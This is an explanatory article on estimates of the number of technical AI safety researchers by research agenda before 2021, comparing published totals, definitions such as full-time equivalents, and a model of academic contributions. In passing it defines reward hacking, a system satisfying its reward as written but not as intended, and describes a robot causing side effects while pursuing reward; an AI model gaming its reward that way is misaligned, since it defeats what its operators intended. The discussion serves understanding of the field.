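# Estimates of the number of technical AI safety researchers by research agenda before 2021

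## Why AI safety researchers were counted, and the terms the counts use

Technical AI safety research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their operators intend. The term excludes AI policy, strategy and public outreach, which the same funders often support. Most people who have tried to measure the field also count only work aimed at very advanced AI, meaning systems that would rival or exceed humans at most tasks.

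Between about 2014 and 2020, career advisers, funders and members of the community published rough estimates of how many people worked full-time on technical AI safety research, ranging from a few dozen to several hundred. Almost nobody estimated how many worked on each research agenda, meaning a stated set of problems and methods that a group of researchers pursues together. The usual division is between agent foundations, a mathematical and philosophical programme about ideal reasoning, and safety research that uses or studies machine learning (ML), the family of methods by which computers learn from data.

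### Who employed the researchers

The oldest of the employers is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford, dates from 2005, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. In 2014 these two did almost all AI safety work, on a combined $1.75 million, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Only part of that work was technical. FHI concentrated on what its staff called macrostrategy and did a little technical research. MIRI had a fairly narrow technical agenda and paid little attention to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which was by then transforming the rest of AI.

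Companies and universities entered the field over the next two years. OpenAI, a research laboratory backed by Elon Musk and Sam Altman, started in 2015. The same year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, awarded research grants funded mostly by Musk, and most of the academics who won them began spending the money in 2016. In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain (Google's deep-learning group), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of safety problems in machine learning that became a reference point for the field. In late August the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016), or CHAI, announced its launch at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded it with $5,555,550 over five years. The centre would work on value alignment, which *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) described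 as training machines to learn what a person really wants, so that they need not rely on their initial programming alone.

Google DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, was also hiring safety researchers, though most of them arrived at the very end of 2016. Not all of this hiring enlarged the field, because several key people moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI and FHI.

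The end of 2020 is a reasonable stopping point because the list of employers changed again right afterwards. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, also formerly of OpenAI, started the Alignment Research Center.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on how an ideal reasoner should believe and decide. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) laid out the programme for MIRI in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They worried that a system smarter than its designers will meet situations, and find strategies, that no test covered. Good behaviour in testing is then weak evidence of how it will behave later, so designers need to know exactly what problem the system is solving and why they should expect it to succeed. They drew a comparison with chess, for which Claude Shannon described in 1950 an idealised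 player that searches the whole tree of possible games. No computer can build that tree, but programmers can learn from the idealised player what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for reasoning in general.

The core of the agenda is called highly reliable agent design. It covers how an agent should model a world that includes itself, how it should choose between actions, how it should reason under logical uncertainty, and how it can trust a successor smarter than itself.

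Logical uncertainty is the easiest of these to picture. A ball enters a closed box through one chute, passes through a Rube Goldberg machine, and comes out through one of two other chutes. Ordinary probability theory handles an observer who does not know which machine is in the box well, but it cannot represent the uncertainty of an observer who has the complete blueprint and still cannot figure out where the ball will emerge. The theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Real reasoners are nearly always in the second observer's position, for instance when one program has to predict what another will do.

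One approach, which doesn't require training a model, is to assign probabilities to sentences of formal logic, including the sentence that is true exactly when the ball drops into the top chute. Perfectly consistent probabilities would require unlimited powers of deduction. A limited reasoner can instead consider any assignment of true and false that looks consistent so far, and discard it when a contradiction turns up. The reasoner still needs probabilities to start from. Soares and Fallenstein reported that other researchers had defined an attractive starting point, but that two more had then proved that no computation can approximate it.

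### ML-based safety and prosaic alignment

ML-based safety is safety research that uses or studies machine-learning systems. It includes learning from human feedback, robustness (keeping a system reliable in unfamiliar conditions) and interpretability (finding out how a trained model arrives at its outputs). The June 2016 list comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which illustrates most of the list with an imaginary cleaning robot.

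Suppose a robot learns by reinforcement, which means it tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much numerical reward as it can. It earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the robot could also ruin electrical sockets, walls and many other things. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked at penalising change in general. The crudest version measures how far the room has drifted from its starting state, but a robot under that penalty would resist every change, including those that other people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot stood still. This fails when standing still is itself dangerous, such as when the robot is carrying something heavy. They proposed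 experiments for each of the five problems on their list, and a student with a simulated room could start on this one at once.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), agent foundations starts with the least understood long-term problems, while the list by Amodei and colleagues starts with the long-term problems that apply most directly to present systems. Their subjects still overlap. MIRI loosely paired its topic of realistic world-models with "reward hacking" on the other list, in which a system finds a shortcut that satisfies its reward as written but not as intended.

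Prosaic alignment is a narrower term within ML-based safety. Paul Christiano, one of the six researchers behind the 2016 list, introduced it later that year for the task of aligning advanced AI built by scaling up existing techniques, without new insights into the nature of intelligence. Teaching a warehouse robot to explore without breaking things is ML-based safety, whatever the researcher thinks about superhuman AI. Prosaic alignment researchers are concerned with superhuman AI in particular, and assume it will be a much larger system of the same kind as those that already exist.

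*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an experiment by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, fits both descriptions. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which behaviour was better. One neural network learned to predict the answers and turned its predictions into a reward, and a second network trained on that reward. With about an hour of human judgement, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip without a hand-written reward. The learning algorithm was standard, and only the source of the reward was unusual.

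### Headcount and full-time equivalents

A headcount is the number of distinct people working in a field, regardless of how much time each spends on it. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the labour of one person working full-time, so two half-time researchers count as one FTE.

The choice of unit can change which agenda appears larger. If three people work full-time on agent foundations at an institute, and six people in universities and companies each spend a quarter of their time on ML-based safety, the ML side is twice as large by headcount but half as large in FTE (1.5 against 3). A count of only full-time safety researchers would include no one on the ML side.

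The numbers are invented, but the pattern has some basis. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that its typical academic grant paid for part of a professor's time and much of the time of several students. Industry researchers also often split their time between safety and other projects, and the 2017 funding review had to estimate the share each person spent on safety from conversations. Most of MIRI's research staff did not divide their time this way. A headcount therefore tends to make ML look larger relative to agent foundations than an FTE count does.

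### What the counts were for

The first use of these counts was to measure neglectedness, which is how few people or resources a problem receives. Career advisers and funders care about it because they expect diminishing returns, with the first people to enter a field taking the most promising problems. One recruit enlarges a field of 50 people by 2 percent and a field of 5,000 by 0.02 percent. Open Philanthropy made neglectedness one of its three criteria for choosing causes, along with importance and tractability. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky judged the risks of advanced AI to be highly neglected, after his staff had put substantial work into mapping the researchers, funders and institutions involved.

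Such counts also informed career choices. The advice charity 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people were working on how to make AI safe. The 2020 essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* cites that estimate as an example of why effective altruists (members of a movement that looks for the most useful ways to spend money and working time) had taken up the subject. The essay argues that academics in adjacent areas make a contribution of at least the same order of magnitude as the movement's own, although its author had low confidence in the particular estimates. If that is right, the small totals reflect the size of one community more than the total effort on the problem, and how neglected AI safety appears depends heavily on who is counted.

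Funders had another reason to count researchers. Dewey pointed out that nobody can run several experiments on the long-term course of civilisation, so a funder gets little feedback on whether its grants help. He could at least track the field's growth from year to year. A total is enough for that purpose and for judging neglectedness, which probably explains why so few of the early counts include a breakdown by agenda.

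The breakdown by agenda matters more for an argument about history. Later writers disagree, or at least differ in emphasis, about when the field stopped being mainly about agent foundations, if it ever was. *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, dates the start of a "partial paradigm shift" towards pragmatic, empirical work to around OpenAI's founding. *Diary of a Doomer*, a professor's memoir, says pragmatic safety research gained ground slowly for a few years and surged only from 2020. Both could be right, since a shift can begin years before most people have made it. Headcounts by agenda would show when most researchers had moved to pragmatic work. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* judged that MIRI's agenda was still the largest coherent research project at the start of 2017, and headcounts would also show whether it was larger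 than all the others combined.

Data on spending and publications are easier to collect than researchers' names, but both distort the split between ML-based safety and agent foundations. The 2017 review used budgets and assumed that every industry safety researcher cost about $300,000 a year. A researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI therefore added roughly ten times as much to spending as before, and ML-based safety appeared to grow by far more than one person. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* follows 23 research directions through notable events and preprints, and the two records often diverge. For example, the last event for reward modelling is in 2017, while papers on it continue to 2025. Neither record would pick up a researcher who stopped publishing, and near the end of 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of not disclosing its research by default, so papers after 2018 understate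 agent foundations. Counting people avoids the errors of both methods but takes a lot of investigation.

### The steps of a count

The published totals give a first range. Splitting it by agenda takes four steps, and each involves a decision that can change the result.

1. Choose who counts. Students, research engineers, managers and academics whose work is relevant but who never describe it as AI safety are the hard cases.
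2. List the people at each organisation in a given year. Dates matter here, because a researcher who joined DeepMind in December 2016 was on the staff that year and did almost none of that year's work.
3. Assign each person to an agenda. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has a short cut, a single category for each organisation, with all of MIRI under agent foundations. Yet MIRI announced in 2016 that it would give about half its time to a new machine-learning agenda.
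4. Combine the lists and remove double-counting, which happens when one person appears under two organisations or on two lists. Dario Amodei signed the 2016 list of problems from Google Brain and the 2017 experiment from OpenAI. Christiano signed the first from Berkeley and the second from OpenAI, and Soares and Fallenstein had already cited him in 2014 for his work on logical uncertainty.

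## The estimates published at the time and soon after

Almost none of the published totals for the years before 2021 came from a list of individuals. The clearest exception is a spreadsheet compiled in September 2018 by a user of LessWrong, a discussion forum that many safety researchers read. Most of the other figures are upper limits, round guesses or recollections.

The charity 80,000 Hours estimated the total at fewer than 100 people in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (Wiblin, 2017). Its co-founder Benjamin Todd wrote on Twitter in 2022 that the field had grown from about 30 researchers in 2017. A Vox article put the number of full-time technical workers at about 50. The last two figures appear in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), a forum post whose author gathered earlier estimates before making a new one. Hogarth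 and Benaich (2021) gave totals for 2021 in *State of AI Report*, their annual slides on the industry. Several forum posts from 2022 also give round numbers, and one includes a guess at the field's size ten years earlier.

| Source and date | Number | Year described | Unit | What it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post against despair, 2022 | about 5 | about 2012 | people working full-time | technical AI safety | recollection or guess |
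| Wiblin, 2017 | fewer than 100 | 2017 | people working "directly" | making AI safe, probably including strategy | upper limit, after interviews |
| Todd, 2022 | about 30 | 2017 | researchers | AI safety groups | recollection |
| LessWrong user, early 2019 | 37, plus MIRI's researchers | September 2018 | people with a safety focus | mostly work aimed at very advanced AI | spreadsheet |
| The same user | 38 | September 2018 | people working part-time | safety work at varying shares of their time | spreadsheet |
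| Vox, 2018 or 2020 | about 50 | 2018 or 2020 | people working full-time | technical AI safety | journalist's figure, second-hand |
| Hogarth and Benaich, 2021 | fewer than 100 | 2021 | researchers | long-term alignment at seven organisations | their own research |
| Hogarth and Benaich, 2021 | fewer than 50 | 2021 | researchers working full-time | AI safety at the major AI labs | their own research |
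| *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, 2022 | 450 | 2021 | highly engaged effective altruists | AI safety of any kind | second-hand |
| Forum posts, 2022 | 100–200, or about 150 | 2022 | people working full-time | technical AI safety | round figures without a list |
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | about 300 | 2022 | people | reducing existential risk from AI | judgement from a database |

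### The career advisers' figures for 2017

80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (April 2016) put funding for research on the risks of superintelligent machines at well under $10 million a year, but did not estimate how many people worked on it. Wiblin's 2017 profile estimated that worldwide spending on making machine intelligence safe was $9 million that year, up from $3 million in 2015, and that fewer than 100 people were working directly on the problem. One footnote supports both figures, so they probably share an origin. The profile cites only the spending figure for its neglectedness score of 8 out of 12.

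Dividing the money by the number of people gives a rough check. If 100 people had shared $9 million, each would have received $90,000 for salary and overheads. The 2017 funding review assumed $300,000 for an industry researcher, and at that rate $9 million pays for 30 people. The money probably supported between 30 and 100 people, and close to 100 only if most of them worked for low-paying non-profits. This range excludes academics paid by their universities.

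Wiblin's figure also seems to cover more than technical research. His profile treats strategy and policy research as direct work on the problem, and his list of the ten most significant organisations includes AI Impacts, which forecasts progress in AI, and a group at Yale that studied the global politics of AI. The figure presumably excludes administrators and fundraisers, although he thought that around half the staff of a research organisation do work of that kind. He had interviewed people who knew their own part of the field well, including Nate Soares of MIRI, Jan Leike of DeepMind and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, but his list of organisations has no staff numbers, so readers cannot reconstruct the total from it.

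In the profile's one remark about where the researchers worked, Wiblin wrote that most were in universities and in technology companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. MIRI was neither, so if he was right, its staff were already a minority of the researchers in 2017. But he was advising readers on where to look for work, and he may have been thinking of future openings as much as existing staff.

Todd's figure for the same year is a recollection from five years later, when he was answering the claim that AI safety had become saturated. He estimated that about ten groups had about ten researchers each, or 100 in all, while more than 100,000 people worked on AI capabilities (research that makes AI systems more powerful). *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* lists 21 technical groups for 2022, eleven of them with ten or more researchers, so Todd seems to have been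 thinking of the larger groups.

Growth from 30 to 100 in five years is about 27 percent a year. At a steady rate, the field would have had about 38 researchers in 2018, 49 in 2019 and 62 in 2020. These figures are imprecise because they are interpolated between two round numbers, but they can be compared with the other totals.

Todd's estimate of 30 is consistent with Wiblin's "fewer than 100", since Wiblin gave an upper limit and Todd counted only researchers. By Todd's estimates, the field more than tripled between 2017 and 2022. Reading Wiblin's figure as "about 100" would hide this growth, because Todd's total for 2022 is also 100.

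The lowest estimate comes from the 2022 forum post against despair, which argues that slow progress on alignment was unsurprising because so few people had tried. It puts the number working full-time on technical AI safety at about 150 at the time of writing and "more like five" ten years earlier. The post later gives the 2022 total as "around one hundred", so its figures are rough and "five" probably means no more than a handful. That is still plausible, since FHI had a staff of five in 2011, according to Wiblin, and little of its research was technical.

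### The spreadsheet of September 2018

In early 2019 a LessWrong user wanted to compare the past year's progress on AI capabilities with its progress on safety. The user thought this was nearly impossible to measure, so they asked how much money and how many researchers had gone into each.

One respondent estimated from indirect evidence that there were about 10,000 capabilities researchers. About 8,500 people had attended NeurIPS and 4,000 had attended ICML, both machine-learning conferences. Google AI had about 2,000 researchers, and DeepMind had about 700 staff. The respondent expected a more careful estimate to be within a factor of ten of this one.

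In September 2018, another respondent counted 37 researchers with a safety focus, not including MIRI's, and 38 more who worked on safety part of the time. The 37 mostly focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, and had at least PhD-level training. The respondent offered to email the spreadsheet and said a copy was in the Google group on AI safety that 80,000 Hours ran.

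Excluding MIRI, the spreadsheet gives a headcount of 75 people, 37 full-time and 38 part-time. Converting this to full-time equivalents requires a guess at how much time the part-timers gave. If each gave a quarter of their time, the total is 46.5, and if each gave half, it is 56. The number of MIRI researchers has to be added to all of these totals.

This count comes closer than any of the other totals to a division by agenda because it lists MIRI separately. However, some of the 37 may have worked on agent foundations outside MIRI, and some of MIRI's researchers may have worked on machine learning. It is also unclear whether "PhD level" includes doctoral students. That matters for CHAI, where one participant's estimate of 8 to 11 full-time equivalents for 2018 had to allow for summer interns and students who arrived in August.

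The discussion also showed why such counts were rare. One user thought the field was small enough for anyone to count by hand. Another replied that most outsiders had no idea how many interns or new students CHAI took, and doubted that they could name everyone on OpenAI's safety team without someone to correct their mistakes. The two arrived at a simpler method, in which someone at each organisation gives its approximate size and one person adds up the answers. This is quick, but without names nobody can check the total for double-counting.

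*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* also contains the number 37, by coincidence. That figure is the number of people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and whom its author knew to be working full-time.

### The date of the Vox figure

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* dates Vox's total of about 50 to 2020, which is doubtful. The article is most likely *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, which the EA Handbook (2020), a collection of introductory readings, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 November 2020. The repost links to a Vox address dated 21 December 2018. Someone who found the article through the repost could easily take 2020 for its year, although Vox may also have revised the text between those dates.

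The figure of 50 could describe 2018 or 2020, which matters in a field growing by a quarter each year. The date in the address makes 2018 the better guess. In that case, the figure matches the September spreadsheet, assuming MIRI had about 13 researchers. If it describes 2020, it is below the 62 implied by Todd's growth rate, though rounding in Todd's numbers could explain the gap. As an estimate for 2020, the figure may be two years out of date and is therefore probably too low.

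### Seven organisations in 2021

Hogarth and Benaich, who are investors, estimated, citing their own research, that fewer than 100 researchers at seven leading organisations were working on long-term alignment. They described this as making sure that increasingly powerful systems have goals in line with humanity's, and they left out safety work on nearer-term problems. In their summary, they also estimated that fewer than 50 researchers were working full-time on AI safety at the major AI labs. The larger total includes academic groups as well as companies, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

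The slides also give the share of each organisation's staff who worked on alignment, which was highest at Anthropic, at 42 percent. DeepMind had the largest and most established team. The slides separately mention several smaller ventures, including the Alignment Research Center, the ten-person Redwood Research, and David Krueger's new position at Cambridge. If those ventures were not among the seven organisations, the world had more alignment researchers than the slide's total, and perhaps more than 100.

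The figure describes October 2021, after a year in which staff had moved between organisations. Many of Anthropic's early staff had come from OpenAI, and Redwood's founder, Buck Shlegeris, had come from MIRI. Such moves change the counts for individual organisations but not the field's total. The 2021 total, adjusted for a year of recruitment, is therefore a fair guide to the end of 2020, but the numbers for individual organisations are a poor one.

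According to *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, about 450 of the roughly 2,000 highly engaged members of the effective altruism movement worked on AI safety in 2021. That is more than four times Hogarth and Benaich's upper limit for the same year. The figure can include policy analysts, organisers and grant-makers, as well as people who work outside the leading laboratories.

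### Totals that depend on other totals

Several of the figures for 2021 and 2022 derive from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites a presentation for the estimate that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on technical alignment in 2021. The presentation is probably the one by Hogarth and Benaich. If so, the original count covered only seven organisations and was later repeated as a worldwide count.

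The State of AI Report (2022) estimated that large AI labs had 300 safety researchers, compared with under 100 a year before. The earlier total included academic groups but covered only long-term alignment, so some of the apparent increase may come from counting a wider range of work.

A range of 100 to 200 circulated in 2022, but no one pointed to a list that supported it. One forum user called it the latest estimate they had heard and admitted to having no great reference for it. The user compared it with the 2021 slide and thought a somewhat larger number was reasonable, because Hogarth and Benaich had left out independent researchers and lesser-known organisations and the field had grown since. A post that urged people early in their careers to try technical safety research used the same range. The figure of 150 is the midpoint of the range and may be the same estimate in another form,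 although compilations list the two separately.

The unit of the range was also uncertain. In one forum discussion, a participant said they had meant 100 to 200 full-time equivalents. Another participant, asked for the rough size of the field, guessed 600, counting anyone "currently working seriously on at least one alignment project". Because this second definition is looser, both figures could be right about the same group of people.

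Three estimates for 2022 are each about 300, but they count different groups. The State of AI Report counted safety researchers at large labs. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* counted all full-time technical safety researchers. 80,000 Hours counted everyone working directly to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. It based its number on AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and warned that the database might omit some organisations, count some people twice, or include people who had left. The estimate's 90 percent interval was 100 to 1,500.

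The charity had a database to work from in 2022, and the upper bound of its estimate was still fifteen times the lower bound. The figures for earlier years have no interval, and nothing suggests that Wiblin or Todd had better data for 2017.

80,000 Hours was also connected to many of these estimates. It published Wiblin's upper limit and the 2022 estimate, its co-founder gave the figure of 30 from memory, and its Google group hosted the 2018 spreadsheet. In such a small community, people almost certainly saw one another's figures. The spreadsheet and the research by Hogarth and Benaich most clearly involved new counting, though Hogarth and Benaich may have asked some of the same people.

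### What the funders published

Open Philanthropy appears to have published no headcount of safety researchers between 2015 and 2020. Its public statements were about how neglected the field was. One of its shallow investigations, brief studies used to decide whether to look further, described how advanced AI might cause harm through misuse or through powerful systems whose values conflict with humanity's. In 2016, Karnofsky judged the cause highly neglected and announced a bigger "bet" on it that year than on any of the organisation's other focus areas, though not necessarily in money.

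Dewey's 2017 overview of the field divided it by type of risk. Strategic risks depend on how governments, companies and other influential actors respond to advanced AI. Misalignment risks arise when AI systems do not reliably do what people want. Agent foundations and ML-based safety both address misalignment, so they fall into the same category. The division is useful to a funder choosing between policy work and technical work, but it doesn't help anyone compare the technical agendas.

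*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, which compiles past estimates, also lists none from a funder. Open Philanthropy's staff may well have kept a private list. A grant-maker could look at each candidate individually because the field was so small, and needed a total less than a career adviser writing for thousands of readers did.

### The missing census by agenda

In 2022 a LessWrong user wrote in a reply that there was no census of how many people worked on each alignment agenda. The user called the general lack of such data "a moderately-sized oversight" by the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and had wanted to make a census as a side project but had not found the time.

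The writer suggested some partial substitutes. One was a 2019 survey of what leaders of effective altruist organisations thought about their need for talent, and another was a 2020 survey of which causes members considered most important. Neither survey counts researchers. Another substitute was the chart by Hogarth and Benaich, which does have numbers but sorts organisations into industry and academic laboratories. This leaves no obvious place for an independent non-profit such as MIRI, where most of the work on agent foundations took place.

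The last of these, a 2021 review of every active alignment organisation, gave no staff numbers and left out independent researchers such as John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy. Both worked on mathematical theory close to agent foundations. A count based on a list of organisations would miss them and so understate the number of people working on agent foundations.

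## Choosing who counts as a technical AI safety researcher

No census of these researchers exists, and anyone making one must first decide whom to include. Most people who made the early estimates never wrote down their rules, which is one reason the estimates are hard to compare. The clearest published rules come from 80,000 Hours, which raised its estimate from 300 people to about 400 in December 2022. Hilton (2023) explained whom he had counted and left out in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* He estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) working directly on existential risk from AI, and thought about three quarters of them did technical research and the rest worked on strategy, governance and advocacy.

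Hilton wrote his rules for 2022, but the doubtful cases were much the same in 2016.

### Full-time researchers or full-time equivalents

Writers sometimes confuse the number of full-time researchers with the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Stephen McAleese said he would count only full-time researchers, then said he was counting FTEs, which include part-time work. The difference can be large, since about half the people in the September 2018 spreadsheet, excluding MIRI, worked on safety part-time.

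Hilton counted full-time equivalents (FTEs) and included only time spent on work related to existential risks. A DeepMind researcher who gave two days a week to reward hacking and three to game-playing would add 0.4 to his total. Laboratories don't publish how their researchers divide their time, so he started from the staff and researchers that AI Watch listed at each organisation and used his judgement for the rest. This kind of estimate multiplies a headcount by a guess at the share of time spent on safety. If a counter assumes that part-timers gave a quarter of their week to safety when they gave half, the estimate for ML-based safety will be too low, while the estimate for agent foundations, which had few part-timers, will hardly change.

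### Doctoral students, interns and trainees

Doctoral students do research while they are still learning how to do it. Hilton left out people who saw themselves as on a path towards a safety job but were still building their skills. By that test, a third-year student who writes papers on reward learning probably counts, and a first-year student taking courses does not.

McAleese used a broader definition. His technical total of 277 includes 80 people he listed as "Other". He found them by going through recent authors on the Alignment Forum and removing those who worked at organisations already on his list. They included established independent researchers, master's and doctoral students, and participants in SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for newcomers to alignment research. This group makes up 29 percent of his total, and he gave a range of 15 to 150 for its size.

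The estimates for CHAI, the Berkeley centre, show how much this choice can change the count for a single organisation. Gavin Leech, who counted the field in 2020, put CHAI at 41 and later explained that he had included PhD students. A critic replied in 2022 that its entire staff was 24, including visiting fellows and assistants. McAleese's figure for 2022 was 25, and he counted the centre's many graduate students and interns as full-time researchers. A 2025 table of organisations lists 10 FTEs at CHAI, and Ben Plaut, who works there, replied that about 18 was right for technical staff. Changes in staff may explain some of this variation, but the last two figures are for the same group in the same year.

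The number of interns counted also depends on timing. Someone who spends three summer months at an organisation counts as one person in an August headcount, does not appear in a December headcount, and counts as a quarter of an FTE over the year.

Including students mainly raises the count for ML-based safety, because most agent foundations researchers worked at MIRI, which had no doctoral programme. If everyone in training were included, trainees would make up most of the count for both agendas. By 2020, the 80,000 Hours Google group on AI safety had 400 members, almost all of them junior.

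### Engineers and support staff

McAleese used "researcher" for research engineers and analysts as well as research scientists. Hilton also counted engineers and other staff who worked directly on safety research. He left out machine-learning engineers who build systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use those systems.

Under Hilton's rule, the people who programmed the reward predictor in the 2017 experiment on human preferences would count. The people who had written the standard learning algorithm would not, although the simulated robot needed both to learn its backflip. An engineer at a company could count one month and not the next. How engineers are counted affects estimates for ML-based safety much more than for agent foundations, where most of the work was done on paper.

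Hilton put operations staff, managers and other people in supporting jobs in a separate category called complementary roles. He estimated that there were roughly 800 FTEs in these roles, twice the number of people working directly on the problem, based on the ratio of researchers to staff at organisations for which AI Watch had enough data. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 2 to 2,357. Leaving these roles out is simplest when comparing research agendas.

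### Relevant work with a different aim

Hilton's most consequential rule was to exclude what he called indirect work. He left out much research on AI ethics and the safety of present systems because it aims to prevent other harms, though it may also help with existential risk. He also left out people working on other problems that might affect that risk, such as great-power conflict or institutional decision-making, but few of them do technical AI research.

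One reader objected that Hilton's rule leaves out many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from the work of those it includes. If two people do the same research on robustness, one because of worries about superhuman AI and the other because hospitals need reliable scanners, the rule counts only the first. There is a case for this, since the first person will probably choose a more relevant problem next time. But applying the rule requires knowing people's motives, which are hard to find out. A forum user who spent about two hours reading academics' papers and websites could summarise the work quickly but struggled to see why they were doing it. Leech had several times met academics who were interested in aligning AGI but had left no public evidence of it.

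Counting researchers by their aims is easier at MIRI, which published its reasons for doing its research, than in a university computer science department, so this method will miss more machine learning researchers. The alternative is to count people by the content of their work.

### Leech's model of academic research

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, which Leech wrote as a doctoral student in 2020, applies this alternative about as broadly as possible. He defined AI safety as anything that helps solve the problem of controlling AGI, whatever the researcher's intent.

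Leech's case for a large academic contribution, comparable to that of the effective altruism movement, depends on two overlaps. Some capabilities work also contributes to short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems. Robustness is the usual example, because a system that fails whenever its input is noisy is both unsafe and not very capable. Some short-term safety work, in turn, will help to align much more advanced systems. Leech pointed out that transparency, which gives people more direct access to what a trained system has learned, was a core part of six of the eleven alignment proposals that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised. Academics were publishing a great deal on transparency, mostly for reasons other than alignment.

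He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and then tried to find the share of their work that was relevant to long-term safety. He called this share SR:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
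- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

The first product covers capabilities researchers whose work falls within both overlaps, and the second covers short-term safety researchers, whose work needs to fall within only one. Multiplying SR by the number of academics gives a number of people.

This example uses invented percentages, not Leech's. If there are 90,000 academics and C is 50 percent, CS 5 percent, S 2 percent and SL 10 percent, then 45,000 people work on capabilities, and 2,250 of them do work that overlaps with short-term safety. Another 1,800 work on short-term safety itself, for a total of 4,050. A tenth of these, or 405, do work relevant to long-term safety, and more than half of the 405 are capabilities researchers.

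Leech then assumed that this academic work was 80 percent less effective per unit than work aimed explicitly at AGI, which reduces 405 people to the equivalent of 81. The figure of 81 measures useful effort, not the number of researchers.

| Academics | CS | SL | People doing relevant work | Equivalent after the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 5% | 10% | 405 | 81 |
| 84,000 | 5% | 10% | 378 | 76 |
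| 103,000 | 5% | 10% | about 464 | 93 |
| 90,000 | 20% | 10% | 1,080 | 216 |
| 90,000 | 5% | 1% | about 40 | 8 |

C stays at 50 percent and S at 2 percent throughout these illustrations. Varying the number of academics within Leech's range makes little difference. SL matters far more because it multiplies both halves of the formula, and it is also the least well-known number. Leech accepted that if short-term and long-term safety were separate problems, the relevant share would be close to zero.

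He meant the estimate as a lower bound, so he made other cautious choices. He guessed that about a third of the movement's own safety research took place at universities, and he left that out of the academic side, along with prominent centres such as FHI and CHAI. He also left out companies, which published about a tenth as many AI papers as academia. He counted only computer scientists working on AI, although he thought that work on decision theory or moral uncertainty could be just as relevant.

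That last omission affects the comparison between agendas. Nearly all of the people Leech's formula picks out would be machine-learning researchers, although his own examples of useful academic work include two that look much like agent foundations: AIXI (2000), a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, and Gödel machines (2003), programs that rewrite themselves once they have proved that the change is an improvement. A fair comparison would widen the agent foundations count in the same way, to include logicians, decision theorists and philosophers, but no published count seems to have tried this.

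### What other researchers made of the model

Buck Shlegeris gave about a 30 percent chance that Leech was roughly right about how much each side contributed. He thought it more likely that the discount should be larger, because alignment probably needs focused attention and people trying to do something else will not help much with its core problems. He suggested working backwards from results, and guessed that the movement's researchers had done about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value.

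His guess can be turned into a discount. If the movement had 100 full-time researchers and produced 70 percent of the value, everyone else produced as much as 43 such researchers would. Spread over the 405 academics in the example, that is a discount of about 89 percent. If the movement had 300 researchers, the discount would be 68 percent, which is smaller than Leech's figure, so the method only works for someone who already knows the size of the field.

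Shlegeris also pointed out that Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions from about two decades, but then judged two from the movement in 2019 alone to be more significant. Leech answered that he had just happened across the nine, and that if someone with his limited knowledge of AI could find that many, there were probably many more.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, broadly agreed with Shlegeris and would have been surprised if most of the academic areas on Leech's list mattered much for aligning AGI. He also doubted that the overlap made the field meaningfully less neglected. Many academics study animals, and some of their findings bear on animal suffering, but it would be odd to conclude from this that animal welfare gets plenty of attention. But Shah expected people outside the movement to do much more safety work in future, possibly more in companies than in universities.

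Benjamin Todd accepted Leech's central point but noted that almost every cause benefits from work in neighbouring fields, so the academic contribution should lower the priority of AI safety only if AI safety benefits more from such work than other causes do. He thought the contribution probably did make AI safety look less neglected compared with climate change, though perhaps not compared with other very small fields.

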